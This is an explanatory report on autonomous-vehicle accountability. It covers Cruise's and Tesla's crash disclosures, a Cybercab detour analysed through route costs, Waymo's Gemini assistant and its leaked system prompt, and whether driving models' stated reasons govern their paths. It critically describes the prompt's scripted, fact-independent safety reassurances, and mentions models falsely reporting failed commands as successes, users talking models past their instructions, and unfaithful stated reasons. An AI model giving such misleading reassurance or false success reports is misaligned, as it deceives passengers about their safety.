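The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, opened separate proceedings. One of its analysts declared that Cruise did not mention the dragging or offer her a video when it called her on 3 October. The Cruise employee who made the call says he offered the video and she declined. Cruise's written answer to the commission on 19 October described the attempt to pull over but again omitted the dragging, although the accompanying video showed it. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million in these proceedings and had offered to pay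 $75,000.

The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its jobs.

### The Key Largo crash

The Florida crash, in April 2019, involved a human driver, George McGee, whose Tesla Model S had Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and accelerate. The car went through a T-junction at more than 50 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told police that he had dropped his phone, looked down, and "ran the stop sign and hit the guy's car," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology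 goes to trial* (2025).

Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and their case could succeed even if McGee was partly at fault. Autopilot sounded a warning when a driver stopped paying attention. If the driver ignored it, the system switched off until the driver put the car in park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this had happened to McGee 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this too speculative, but the court let the jury hear it.

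The plaintiffs also wanted to know what the car had detected. McGee explained why he did not brake, but his statement does not show whether the software had detected the SUV or the people beside it.

### How the missing data turned up

Tesla's cars produced a package of crash data that the company called a *collision snapshot*. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, an Autopilot computer at that time routinely uploaded the data to Tesla after a crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. So there should have been one copy on Tesla's servers and, at least for a while, another in the car.

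Tesla said during the lawsuit that the data could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker called greentheonly, known online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Post's account of what he found in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes, he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

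This was possible because computers often delete a file by marking its space as free for reuse, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. Switching the computer on again may therefore change the evidence. A forensic copy lets an expert search without altering the original.

Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports similar advice from Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in vehicle safety. He describes a small memory card inside the car's main computer, behind the dashboard, whose records can go back to the day of purchase. The data is in a proprietary format and, in his words, "super painful" to extract. Koopman speculated that the plaintiffs' expert had used this card, which fits the reports that the data came from the car's own storage.

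The snapshot showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon, according to The Spokesman-Review. In the San Francisco case, by contrast, the software had lost track of the woman by the moment of impact. If the car did detect Benavides Leon, the failure to stop might have come from how the software used the detection, the limits of what Autopilot was designed to do, or McGee's inattention. The snapshot alone does not establish how much each was to blame.

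### Tesla's account and the verdict

Bolado (2025), in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*, reports that Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction expert, told the jury that Tesla had deleted the car's data after the crash. Moore said, "Here is evidence being changed." The quotation comes from the website of Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm.

Part of this may have an innocent explanation. If Autopilot computers routinely marked crash data for deletion after uploading it, the mark on this copy does not show that anyone at Tesla singled out the Key Largo crash.

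The uploaded copy is harder to explain. The confirmation found on the car's computer shows that Tesla received the snapshot in 2019, but not that the file was still on Tesla's servers when the lawyers asked for it, or that the employees who searched knew where to look. A large company can lose a file, so Tesla may have been honest when it said it could not find this one. But it could have said the same while hiding the file, and the plaintiffs could not tell which was true.

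Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports that a federal jury in Miami returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla in early August 2025. A trial judge or an appeals court can reduce or overturn that award. The verdict on liability for the crash also doesn't settle why the data went missing. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary written from the defence side, draws a different lesson from the case, that companies risk punitive damages when their marketing appears to promise too much.

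### What an outsider could have found out

| | Cruise, San Francisco | Tesla, Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the car's software | Placed a frontal impact on the side of the car, and rejected a valid stopping place because of a map error | The cameras had detected the victim, but the car did not stop; how far the system was at fault was a matter for the trial |
| Access to the record | Cruise had the full video within hours, but gave it to different agencies on different days | Tesla received the data moments after the crash, and later said that it could not find it |
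| How the missing facts emerged | City officials saw the dragging on video, and a politician told a reporter about it | An independent expert searched a copy of the car's own storage |

In San Francisco, an outsider could have discovered the dragging without a court or a regulator, as one of Cruise's engineers pointed out on the first morning. Anyone who had seen footage from before the impact could compare it with social media videos of where the car came to rest, and use markers in the street to see that the car had moved farther after the impact. Reporters had access to both that day, because Cruise was showing them the pre-impact footage.

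A bystander's video could not show why the car moved, because it could not reveal that the software had recorded a side impact or that a lane edge was mislabelled on the map. Cruise removed much of this evidence from the published engineering analysis as confidential business information, including most of the pages on how the car responded after the collision. The Stanford CIS commentary criticises the heavy redaction. Exponent also relied on data that Cruise supplied, and says it cannot guarantee that the data was accurate or complete. Readers can follow the explanation without being able to check it against the logs.

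At Key Largo, the scene and McGee's statement revealed a good deal about the crash but nothing about what the car had detected. McGee's car had stored that information, though no ordinary owner, including McGee, could have read it. Reading it required having the computer, a forensic copy and someone who knew the format. Once the lawyers had all three, they no longer needed Tesla's help to read the data.

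A robotaxi passenger does not have this option, because the company owns the car and can take it away. Cruise had its car back at a company facility by 1:30 a.m., four hours after the crash, and only then began to copy the full record from it. The San Francisco police could have impounded the car first, but they let Cruise remove it in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging.

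## A ten-minute robotaxi trip that took seventy: explaining and checking a route

In September 2026 a man took a Tesla Cybercab from a 99 Ranch Market supermarket to the Domain, a shopping area, both in the north of Austin, Texas. The Cybercab is a two-seat driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The trip normally takes about ten minutes by highway, but the car took seventy to reach the Domain. Unlike the officers on the *Royal Majesty*, the passenger could tell roughly where he was, but he had no way of knowing why the car was taking that route.

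The evidence for this ride is a Reddit post, the comments under it and news stories based on both. Nobody investigated the ride as they would a crash.

### What the rider, other riders and Tesla said

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, quotes the rider's post, which says the car "took me on a massive south detour through East Austin". He paid $20, and when he booked, the app had estimated the price but not the travel time. The post's title, "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", was a joke, since passengers can end a ride whenever they like. According to ClubAlfa's *Tesla Cybercab*, he knew the car would avoid the city's highways but had not expected such a long detour.

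Other riders explained the route in the comments. They said Tesla's robotaxis do not use Austin highways such as MoPac and US-183, and also avoid level crossings, where a road crosses a railway at the same height. The Red Line, a commuter railway, was in the way, so the car had to follow the tracks south on ordinary streets until it could cross them on a bridge in East Austin.

The rider found this explanation plausible, and added that the car "was basically driving parallel to the Red Line the whole way". The route he described is stronger evidence than his agreement, because he knew no more about the software than the commenters did. A car that avoided level crossings would have to stay on one side of the railway until it reached a bridge, whereas a car with a faulty map, for example, could have gone anywhere.

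Tesla has not confirmed any of this. Phonandroid's *Tesla a un souci d'itinéraire avec son Cybercab* reports that the company did not comment on the cause, and Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla’nın otonom taksisi uzun yolu kullandı* reports that it made no official statement about the ride or about level crossings. Tesla's rider guide warns that pulling over may take longer on a highway, but the guide covers all of North America, so the warning does not show which roads the cars in Austin may use. ClubAlfa rightly cautions against blaming the Cybercab's reliance on cameras, since the route alone cannot establish that cause.

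### What passengers see of a route

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists two figures that a passenger reviews before confirming a ride, the estimated fare and the wait time. The wait time is easy to misread as the length of the trip, but it is the time until the car reaches the pickup point, according to Tesla's description of the app in Apple's App Store. A passenger could therefore see "6 minutes" and board a car for a 70-minute trip without the app displaying anything false.

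Once the ride begins, the touchscreen also shows an estimated time of arrival. *Tesla publishes official Cybercab Rider Guide* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a live trip map as well. If these worked normally in Austin, the passenger could have seen soon after boarding that the trip would be long, and pressed "Pull Over".

He may even have been able to find out earlier. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* describes the June 2025 version of the app, which, after booking, gave an estimated time of arrival at the destination while the passenger was still waiting and could cancel. If the app still did this in September 2026, Lambert is slightly too harsh in writing that riders discover the long route only once they are on it.

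Waymo's app draws the route to the destination as a blue line. A passenger would easily see a loop across half a city on it, though a visitor might not recognise the loop as a detour.

Tesla's booking screen misled the passenger by omitting a figure that would probably have changed the decision to book. The app can tell passengers when the cars won't serve a destination. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin's F1 weekend* (2026) reports that searches for some places near the racetrack returned "Service blocked". The Austin passenger got no such notice about roads.

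Other Cybercab passengers have described route reports that were plainly false. Channel 24's *Безпілотне таксі Tesla Cybercab висадило пасажира там, де й підібрало* relays the account of a computer engineer who ordered a car to his hotel. Roadworks had closed a lane at the exit. The car drove forwards and backwards four times, stopped, announced that it had arrived and ended the ride in the hotel car park. The software may announce arrival whenever it ends a trip, regardless of the car's position, but Channel 24 gives no cause. Potter, in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, reports Clarkson's similar complaint that the onboard assistant insisted the car was moving while it stood still.

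Both passengers could refute those reports by looking out of the window. A route is harder to judge that way, because each street on it can look reasonable. The passenger needs a map and some idea of what the route was meant to achieve.

### How software chooses a route

Route-finding software treats a road map as a network. The points are junctions and the links between them are stretches of road. Each link has a cost, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links:

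C(route) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The software looks for the route with the lowest total. The classic method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start and always extends the partial route with the lowest total so far. When the route it would extend next already ends at the destination, no other route can have a lower total, provided that no link has a negative value.

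Which route is "cheapest" depends on the cost someone has assigned to each link. If that cost is travel time, the software finds the fastest route. An operator can add other factors, some of which serve the company more than the passenger.

The operator can ban a road by deleting it from the network or giving it an infinite weight. Bans are often for safety, so they may benefit passengers too, but the company decides how much longer a trip can take because of them. Bans also differ between companies. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to some passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, with Austin to follow.

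**Fleet positioning.** An operator wants its cars near the next customers. This mainly affects which car it sends and where it drops passengers off, since every route to a given destination leaves the car in the same place. But the operator could favour a route past a charging station, or spread its cars over several streets so they do not queue behind one another.

If the fare depends on distance, a longer route brings the operator more money. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Dynamic Pricing Explained* (2025) estimates from riders' reports that the fare was about $1 plus $1 a mile.

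Under that tariff, the direct trip, which Türkiye Gazetesi puts at about 8 kilometres (five miles), would have cost about $6. The $20 Austin fare corresponds to 19 miles. Perhaps the software had already planned the long route when it calculated the price, and the app showed the passenger the cost of the detour but not its duration. The evidence for this is thin. The rider thought $20 was normal for the trip, and the tariff was a year old and only approximate even then (an 11-mile ride cost $13.71, not $12). By September 2026 the fare also depended on the type of car. Channel 24 reports $7.77 for a Cybercab and $12.10 for a Model Y on the same route.

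Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) warns passengers that an unnecessarily complex route can indicate a problem with the car. This is true only if cars without faults seldom take such routes. If a whole fleet avoids highways and level crossings, even cars without faults will make long detours on certain trips every day, so a detour on one of those trips is hardly any evidence of a fault.

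### Why this way and not that way?

A passenger who asks why the car went through East Austin usually has another route in mind, such as the highway. Philosophers call the answer a *contrastive explanation*, an account of why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that a good answer has to point to a difference between the two cases. "The car isn't allowed on highways" does this because it applies to only one of the routes. "The streets in East Austin were open" doesn't explain the choice if the highway was open too.

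The answer depends on which alternative route the passenger asks about. The car could cite the ban on highways to explain why it did not take the highway, but it would need another reason for not crossing the railway at the nearest level crossing.

*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (2021), by Martim Brandão, Amanda Coles and Daniele Magazzeni, presents a way to compute such answers for the maps of walkable surfaces that video games and robots use to find their way. The user asks why the planner chose path A rather than the expected path B. The program searches for changes to the map's weights that would have made B the best path, and gives those changes as the explanation. For the Austin ride, the answer might read: "The shorter route would have been best if the car could use level crossings."

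The mathematical method here is *inverse optimisation*, which starts from a route and finds costs that would make it the best one, the reverse of ordinary route finding. A company knows the real costs, so it can use the method as Brandão and his colleagues did, to work out what would have to change for the passenger's preferred route to be the best. An outsider doesn't know the costs, but can observe the route the car took and look for costs that would explain it.

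The company's explanation will be faithful only if the program that generates it uses the same map and costs as the car's planner. A simplified copy might leave out a penalty that decided the route, and its explanation would sound just as convincing.

### An invented example with three routes

The figures below are invented. They resemble the Austin trip but don't describe the real map or Tesla's costs. Suppose three routes lead from a supermarket to a shopping centre, and the car takes route C.

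| Route | Time | Distance | Uses a highway | Uses a level crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 5 miles | Yes | No |
| B | 24 minutes | 7 miles | No | Yes |
| C | 70 minutes | 20 miles | No | No |

If the company claims that the car took the fastest route, the table shows that the claim is false. C is 60 minutes slower than A and 46 minutes slower than B. The table must use the times the software had when the car set off, because a crash could have closed the highway for an hour. The check requires no other knowledge of the software. The company could say instead that C was "the fastest route the car may use", but that is a different claim, and the company would have to name the restrictions.

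Suppose it names them, and explains that the car may use neither highways nor level crossings. Applying the restrictions separately and then together shows what each one does:

| Restriction | Routes left | Fastest of these |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, 10 minutes |
| No highways | B, C | B, 24 minutes |
| No level crossings | A, C | A, 10 minutes |
| Neither highways nor level crossings | C | C, 70 minutes |

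Only the two restrictions together produce the route the car took, so this explanation fits. Under "no highways" alone, the car would have taken B and arrived after 24 minutes. Lambert attributes the Austin detour mainly to the highway restriction. But if the riders have described the map correctly, that restriction alone can't account for the detour, since the car could have used ordinary streets and a level crossing.

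Inverse optimisation gives the same result in numbers. Suppose that the software doesn't forbid anything but adds a penalty of *h* minutes for using a highway and *x* minutes for using a level crossing. The three routes then cost 10 + *h*, 24 + *x* and 70. C is the best route, or ties for best, if

10 + *h* ≥ 70, so *h* ≥ 60

24 + *x* ≥ 70, so *x* ≥ 46

The route fits a highway penalty of 60 minutes, a penalty of 600 minutes, or an outright ban. The single ride gives only a lower limit for each penalty, so the true figure could be anywhere above it.

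It also fits an entirely different motive. Imagine an operator that bans no roads, charges $1 a mile for the distance driven and reckons that each minute of a car's time costs it 20 cents. Its gain from each route is the fare minus the cost of the time:

- Route A: $5 − $2 = $3
- Route B: $7 − $4.80 = $2.20
- Route C: $20 − $14 = $6

The operator earns most from C, the 70-minute route, which remains its best choice as long as a minute of the car's time is worth less than 25 cents. That is more likely on a quiet afternoon than when other customers are waiting. A passenger who sees only the route can't tell whether the operator chose it to earn more or to avoid highways and level crossings for safety.

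More rides can show whether the car is only avoiding highways and crossings or the operator is seeking higher fares. Suppose a second trip starts and ends on the same side of the railway and has two possible routes, both along ordinary streets. One takes 12 minutes and covers 4 miles, and the other takes 40 minutes and covers 12 miles. A car that only avoids highways and crossings will take the short route. If the operator wants higher fares, its car will take the long route, which gains it $4 instead of $1.60. If cars regularly take the short route on trips like this, that particular hidden motive is refuted.

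Another motive could still fit both trips. For instance, the operator might want camera footage of a district that only route C passes through. If every road carries a penalty of zero, all routes tie for best, so this explanation fits any route, and researchers who use inverse optimisation have to rule it out in advance. A check of this kind can therefore refute a stated reason but not prove it. A reason that has held up over many varied trips deserves more belief than one that has held up over a single trip, particularly if a risky prediction based on it came true, such as that the car would drive for miles beside a railway and turn at the first bridge.

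Someone with a map could test the Austin explanation by looking for a quicker route between the supermarket and the Domain that avoids both highways and level crossings. If there is a suitable bridge or underpass closer than the one the car used, the riders' explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. The car's actual route would be in the app, which in June 2025 kept a history of each ride with its route, distance and fee.

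Tesla could do better, because it can run the planner itself. Before a passenger books, the software could search for a route with and without the restrictions and display both results: "70 minutes on the roads this car can use; about 10 minutes by highway." This would give the passenger a contrastive explanation, based on a counterfactual test, in time to affect his decision.

### The Athens taxi experiment

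Passengers worried about detours long before driverless cars existed. Economists call a taxi ride in a strange city a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, whether the seller provided what was needed. The passenger reaches his destination without knowing whether there was a shorter route.

Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues measured how drivers use this advantage in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). Their assistants took 348 taxi rides in Athens while posing as ordinary passengers, and recorded the routes with GPS receivers. They played the role of a local, a Greek from outside Athens or an English-speaking foreigner. Assistants in different roles took the same trips at about the same time, so that differences in traffic or distance would not explain differences in the route.

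Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, whether Greek or foreign. They also manipulated foreigners' bills more often, for example by applying the wrong tariff or inventing a surcharge, presumably because they expected foreigners not to know the local fares.

The design avoids the main weakness of judging a single ride, which is that one long route has many possible causes, including an honest mistake or a closed street. A closed street delays locals and foreigners alike, so when detours depend on what the passenger seems to know, the driver's interest explains them better than traffic does.

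A robotaxi passenger may know as little about the streets as a foreigner in Athens, though a navigation app on a phone can give an independent estimate of the time. The Athenian drivers earned more by driving further, but a fleet that fixes the fare at booking earns nothing from miles added during the ride. Those miles also use electricity and time, so the operator has good reason to avoid them. That makes deliberate overcharging a less likely explanation for a mid-ride detour, but Tesla's guide calls the fare at booking an estimate, which leaves open whether it can change.

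A fixed fare also moves part of the problem to booking, because the operator can calculate the price from a long route and then charge exactly that price. A local would know whether $20 is a lot for a five-mile trip, but a visitor might just accept it. The manipulated bills in Athens are the closer parallel, because they depended on what the passenger knew about prices.

A fleet may have better information about whether a passenger knows the city than a human driver, who has to guess from an accent. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* states that the company links trip location data to the rider's account, so software could in principle distinguish a regular customer from a first-time visitor. None of the reports on the Austin ride suggests that Tesla does this when choosing a route, and the riders' explanation would apply to everyone who booked the same trip.

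The Athens method would work on a fleet with few changes. Three testers could book the same trip within a few minutes, one using an account with a long local ride history, one a new account and one a foreign phone number. They would repeat this over many trips and compare the quoted fares as well as the routes and times. If the new accounts consistently got longer routes or higher fares, the operator could not blame restrictions on highways and level crossings, because those are the same for all three testers.

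Equal treatment would be less informative. In Athens each driver made his own decision, so testers could detect a dishonest driver by comparing him with an honest one. All the cars in a fleet may run the same planner with the same settings, and a setting that favours the company would then lengthen every tester's ride equally. To detect that, the testers would need to compare the fleet with something outside it, such as a rival's car or a human driver who keeps to the same roads.

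## Waymo's in-car assistant: a voice without access to the driving system

Passengers in the Ojai, Waymo's newest vehicle, may ask its in-car assistant why the car has stopped or is taking a longer route. The assistant is Gemini, Google's AI model, and it receives no live data from the system that drives the car. Waymo announced the assistant in July 2026, and Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirmed on 19 August that it was in the cars.

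### What passengers can ask for

According to 9to5Google (2026), the passenger presses a button in the bottom right corner of the screen, and Gemini appears as an overlay along the bottom. It can set the air conditioning, find a coffee shop, tell the history of a monument or explain how Waymo's service works. The passenger can affect the drive with one spoken command, a request to pull over, which is also available as a button on the screen.

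Waymo compares the assistant to "a helpful passenger" and says it works independently of the Waymo Driver, its driving system. The comparison is a little generous, since the assistant, unlike a human passenger, can't see outside the car.

The announcement also promises "journey information", but doesn't explain how that differs from "real-time driving data". An arrival time is presumably journey information, and a list of objects the sensors have detected is surely driving data. A sensor fault is probably driving data too, so Gemini would be unable to report one.

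### The prototype's instructions

In December 2025 Jane Manchun Wong published the system prompt for an earlier version of the assistant in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. She had found it in the code of Waymo's app. A *system prompt* is text that developers give a language model before any conversation starts, to set its role and limits. This one ran to more than 1,200 lines. As The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* notes, most of the rules have a trigger, an instruction, and often sample answers marked right or wrong.

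The released assistant may follow different rules. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that some of the features the company was testing might never reach riders. At least one thing has changed, since the prototype had no command for pulling over and told passengers to use the button instead. The prompt also shows how the developers wanted the assistant to behave, but language models do not always follow their prompts.

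The identity rule required the assistant never to claim the driving or the sensors as its own. When asked how it sees the road, the assistant had to say that the Waymo Driver uses lidar, cameras and radar. An answer beginning "I use" was marked wrong.

A second rule covered questions and complaints about the driving. The assistant must "NEVER speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the Waymo Driver was doing, or on any accident or news report. It had to decline politely, without sounding defensive or apologetic, and move immediately to a general statement about safety. One approved answer was "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." Some other approved answers began by saying that the assistant "can't" comment on incidents or analyse particular moments. A passenger who heard this would not know whether the assistant lacked the information or was forbidden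 to discuss it, and in the prototype both may have been true.

If a passenger remarked on how smooth the ride was, the sample answer was warmer, beginning "That's wonderful to hear!" and crediting the Waymo Driver's design.

When a nervous passenger asked whether this was safe, or said that something seemed close, the assistant was supposed to acknowledge the feeling and then give "a brief, confident statement". In the sample answer, the assistant says that the driving system "is designed to maintain a safe distance" from whatever it detects and "sees all around the vehicle".

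Other rules required the assistant to be honest. If its data did not contain the information a passenger asked for, it had to say that it could not find the answer, under the instruction "Do not invent an answer." For a failed command to switch on the cabin lights, the instructions gave "The cabin lights are now on" as an example of a wrong reply. The assistant was instead supposed to say that it was having trouble and direct the passenger to the screen. These rules address a weakness of language models, which can report that an action succeeded when it failed because success is the usual report.

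### Which answers depend on the facts

The rules for failed commands and for nervous passengers produce very different kinds of answers, but the passenger hears both in the same friendly voice.

| Situation | Prescribed answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger asks for the cabin lights | Confirms, or admits to having trouble | An error from the lighting command |
| The passenger asks for the car's speed | Gives it, or says that it isn't available | A missing value in the data |
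| The passenger asks whether the ride is safe | The car sees all around and keeps a safe distance | Nothing about the car |
| The passenger complains about a manoeuvre | The system puts safety first | Nothing about the car |

The assistant's confirmation that the lights are on is limited evidence that they are. If the lighting command returned "success" while the bulb was broken, the assistant would repeat the mistake, but it would answer differently if the command returned an error. Its safety answers, however, would be the same whether a sensor was blocked or clean, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they should not change the passenger's estimate of the probability of a fault.

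The wording also affects whether the assistant's statements stay true. "Is designed to maintain a safe distance" describes the engineers' intention, so it remains true even when the car fails to keep that distance. "Sees all around the vehicle" describes the car's present condition and becomes false if a sensor on one side fails, a change the assistant could not detect. Its prescribed reply to a passenger who wants to go faster, that the Waymo Driver "is in full control to ensure a safe and smooth ride," could also become false without the assistant being able to detect it.

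When a passenger asks the car to go faster, the prompt's example of a wrong reply begins "I don't have access to the Waymo Driver's speed". There may be an innocent reason for rejecting this reply. It doesn't address the request, and it may be inaccurate, since another example suggests that the prototype's location function could sometimes return the current speed. Still, a nervous passenger most needs this assistant to admit what it doesn't know, and the sample answer for nervous passengers includes no such admission.

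On nearly all rides the reassurance does no harm, because nothing is wrong and the passenger relaxes. It does harm on the few rides where the passenger has noticed a real problem and, after hearing a confident answer, waits before pressing "Pull over". The prompt lists the assistant's highest priority as safety, privacy and "providing a feeling of security", but on those rides a feeling of security can make the passenger less safe. A better answer would be just as short: "I can't see what the car's sensors see. If you're worried, press Pull over or Support." The prototype had a similar rule for emergencies, which sent passengers to those buttons or to 911, but it applied only if the passenger sounded alarmed rather than anxious.

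### For and against the separation

Waymo has good reason to keep Gemini away from the controls. Language models misunderstand people, and some users can talk them into ignoring their instructions. A passenger's joke about driving like a getaway car should not make the car speed up. These risks justify blocking commands to the driving system, but not withholding information from the assistant. A one-way link could send the assistant fault messages without giving it any influence over the car. Engineers would have to build and secure that link, though the passenger screen already depends on something similar.

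The better argument for withholding the data is that an assistant that doesn't explain the driving can't give a false explanation of it. If Gemini received the list of detected objects, it might explain a stop by naming a pedestrian who just happened to be nearby. The passenger would be inclined to believe this, because an assistant that quotes live data from the car sounds as if it is reporting the driving system's own reasons. Models that both drive and explain have their own version of this problem.

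As a result, the passenger gets a slogan when an answer would be most useful. Waymo's cars can already speak some facts about the driving. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator that contains the company's passenger safety plan, describes an "assistive audio" setting that adds spoken information during the ride, such as why the car is yielding. Waymo offers it mainly for people with impaired vision. If Gemini read those messages out word for word when asked, it would pass on information from the driving system without adding inventions of its own. The messages could still be wrong for the reasons that apply to any display.

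### A ride through a construction zone

In May 2026, two months before Waymo announced its Gemini assistant, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. Their ride provides no evidence about the assistant, but it shows what other sources of information a passenger has when the car itself is the problem.

About five minutes into the trip, on Highway 101, the car tried and failed to merge in a construction zone. Slade says in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away." A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* reports Slade's estimate that the car sped up for roughly 20 seconds and reached 70 mph in the closed lane. The car then left the highway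 and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

Slade heard from Waymo staff at least once and probably twice. He told CBS News that a representative came on the line after the car had stopped. She said that it had seemed stressful from what she could see, and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey, which they did not. He said "No one was picking up" during the drive through the closed lane. But in a post quoted by the motoring site Guessing Headlights, he wrote that "a remote operator or something" had come on just before the trouble started and told them to keep their seat belts on. Both accounts can be true if someone spoke to them before and after the drive through the closed lane, but not during it.

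It matters who was speaking earlier. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) goes further than Slade's post and reports that a remote operator had taken over the vehicle. That is doubtful, because under Waymo's safety plan remote staff normally give the car information and suggestions while it continues to drive itself. They can move it only in very limited circumstances, at very low speed and over a very short distance. If Waymo kept to this plan, nobody was driving the car remotely at 70 mph. The voice may have belonged to someone advising the car on the merge, or to a support agent making a routine call about seat belts, which the plan also provides for. The two would sound alike from the back seat, and the Waymo statements carried by CBS News, ABC7 and SFist do not establish which it was.

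Neither CBS News nor ABC7 reports what the screen showed. According to the safety plan, the screen shows the arrival time, destination details, instructions in case of an interruption, and buttons for support and for pulling over. But the interruption instructions presumably appear only if the system detects an interruption. If the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing would trigger a warning, just as nothing triggered the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm. A Waymo help page has the same gap, since it explains what to do "if your ride stops unexpectedly" and Slade's problem was that the car kept going.

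Remote support is a better source than the screen for this kind of error, because the agents are people. The safety plan says that they get live information about the trip, and that the teams who handle interruptions can look through the car's cameras. Someone looking at a picture of traffic cones can recognise them even if the software has not. The weakness of remote support is time. Waymo says that its staff typically answer calls within 60 seconds:

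70 mph for 20 seconds = about 630 metres

70 mph for 60 seconds = about 1,900 metres

The dangerous part of Slade's ride could therefore have ended before an agent picked up, even if the agent met the usual standard. The "Pull over" button responds sooner, but it relies on the same software to find a safe place to stop.

An assistant that followed the prototype's rules would have added little. If Slade had asked whether this was safe, it would have given the sample answer that the car could see all around it. If he had said that they were about to die, it should have followed the emergency rule and directed him to the same two buttons.

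### What Waymo said afterwards

In its first public statement, within days, Waymo said it had paused freeway rides "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software". SFist notes that the company named no incident. Waymo added that its cars safely get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure counts only the successes and does not separate freeways from city streets. ABC7 reports that official records show seven cases on Bay Area roads in one day that month, and Slade's was probably one of them. To judge the risk, a passenger would need to know how many closed freeway lanes the cars encountered that day. Waymo also offered Slade three free rides worth up to $40 each.

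A more specific explanation followed in June, when Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the company's filing, which gives two possible causes. The cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" may have been "failing to recognize the construction zone". The filing does not specify which sent Slade's car through the cones. Freedom Bunker is not a strong source, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also describes the recall as a response to software that failed to recognise closures.

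Giving Gemini driving data would help a passenger only when the car's estimate of its situation is right, so the difference between the two causes matters. If the car had recognised the construction zone and entered it to avoid something else, an assistant with access could have told Slade so, which would have been alarming but true and useful. If the car had not recognised the zone, the same assistant would have reported an open lane ahead, and live data would have made the error more convincing.

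Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Passengers on those rides that summer had to rely on the company's judgement that the new software worked. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. The department noted that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrections made after May. Waymo replied that the encounters on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused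 freeway rides in its other markets too.

The ban lasts until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. After his ride, Slade had similarly told CBS News that he would find it hard to trust autonomous vehicles until there was an independent study and the data was public.

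## Driving models that state their reasons: does the car do what it says?

Waymo keeps its in-car assistant separate from the driving system. Other developers use a single *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images, outputs a reason such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then outputs a planned trajectory.

A driving model's stated reason would be valuable to passengers and crash investigators if the model's path depended on it. In 2026 several research groups tested this by changing the stated reason or the scene and measuring how far the path moved. False reasons moved the path in some models, but much less than blank camera images did.

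### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a family of these models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a product summary from August 2026, adds details. The model works in three steps:

1. **Input.** It receives four recent frames from each of four cameras and a record of the car's own motion.
2. **Reason.** A language model that also accepts images writes a short text, usually one sentence, which names a driving decision and its cause. NVIDIA calls this a *chain of causation*.
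3. **Path.** A second network, the *action expert*, produces 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It works from the language model's internal activity, not from the finished words.

In terms of probability, with "scene" standing for the images and the motion record:

P(reason, path | scene) = P(reason | scene) × P(path | reason, scene)

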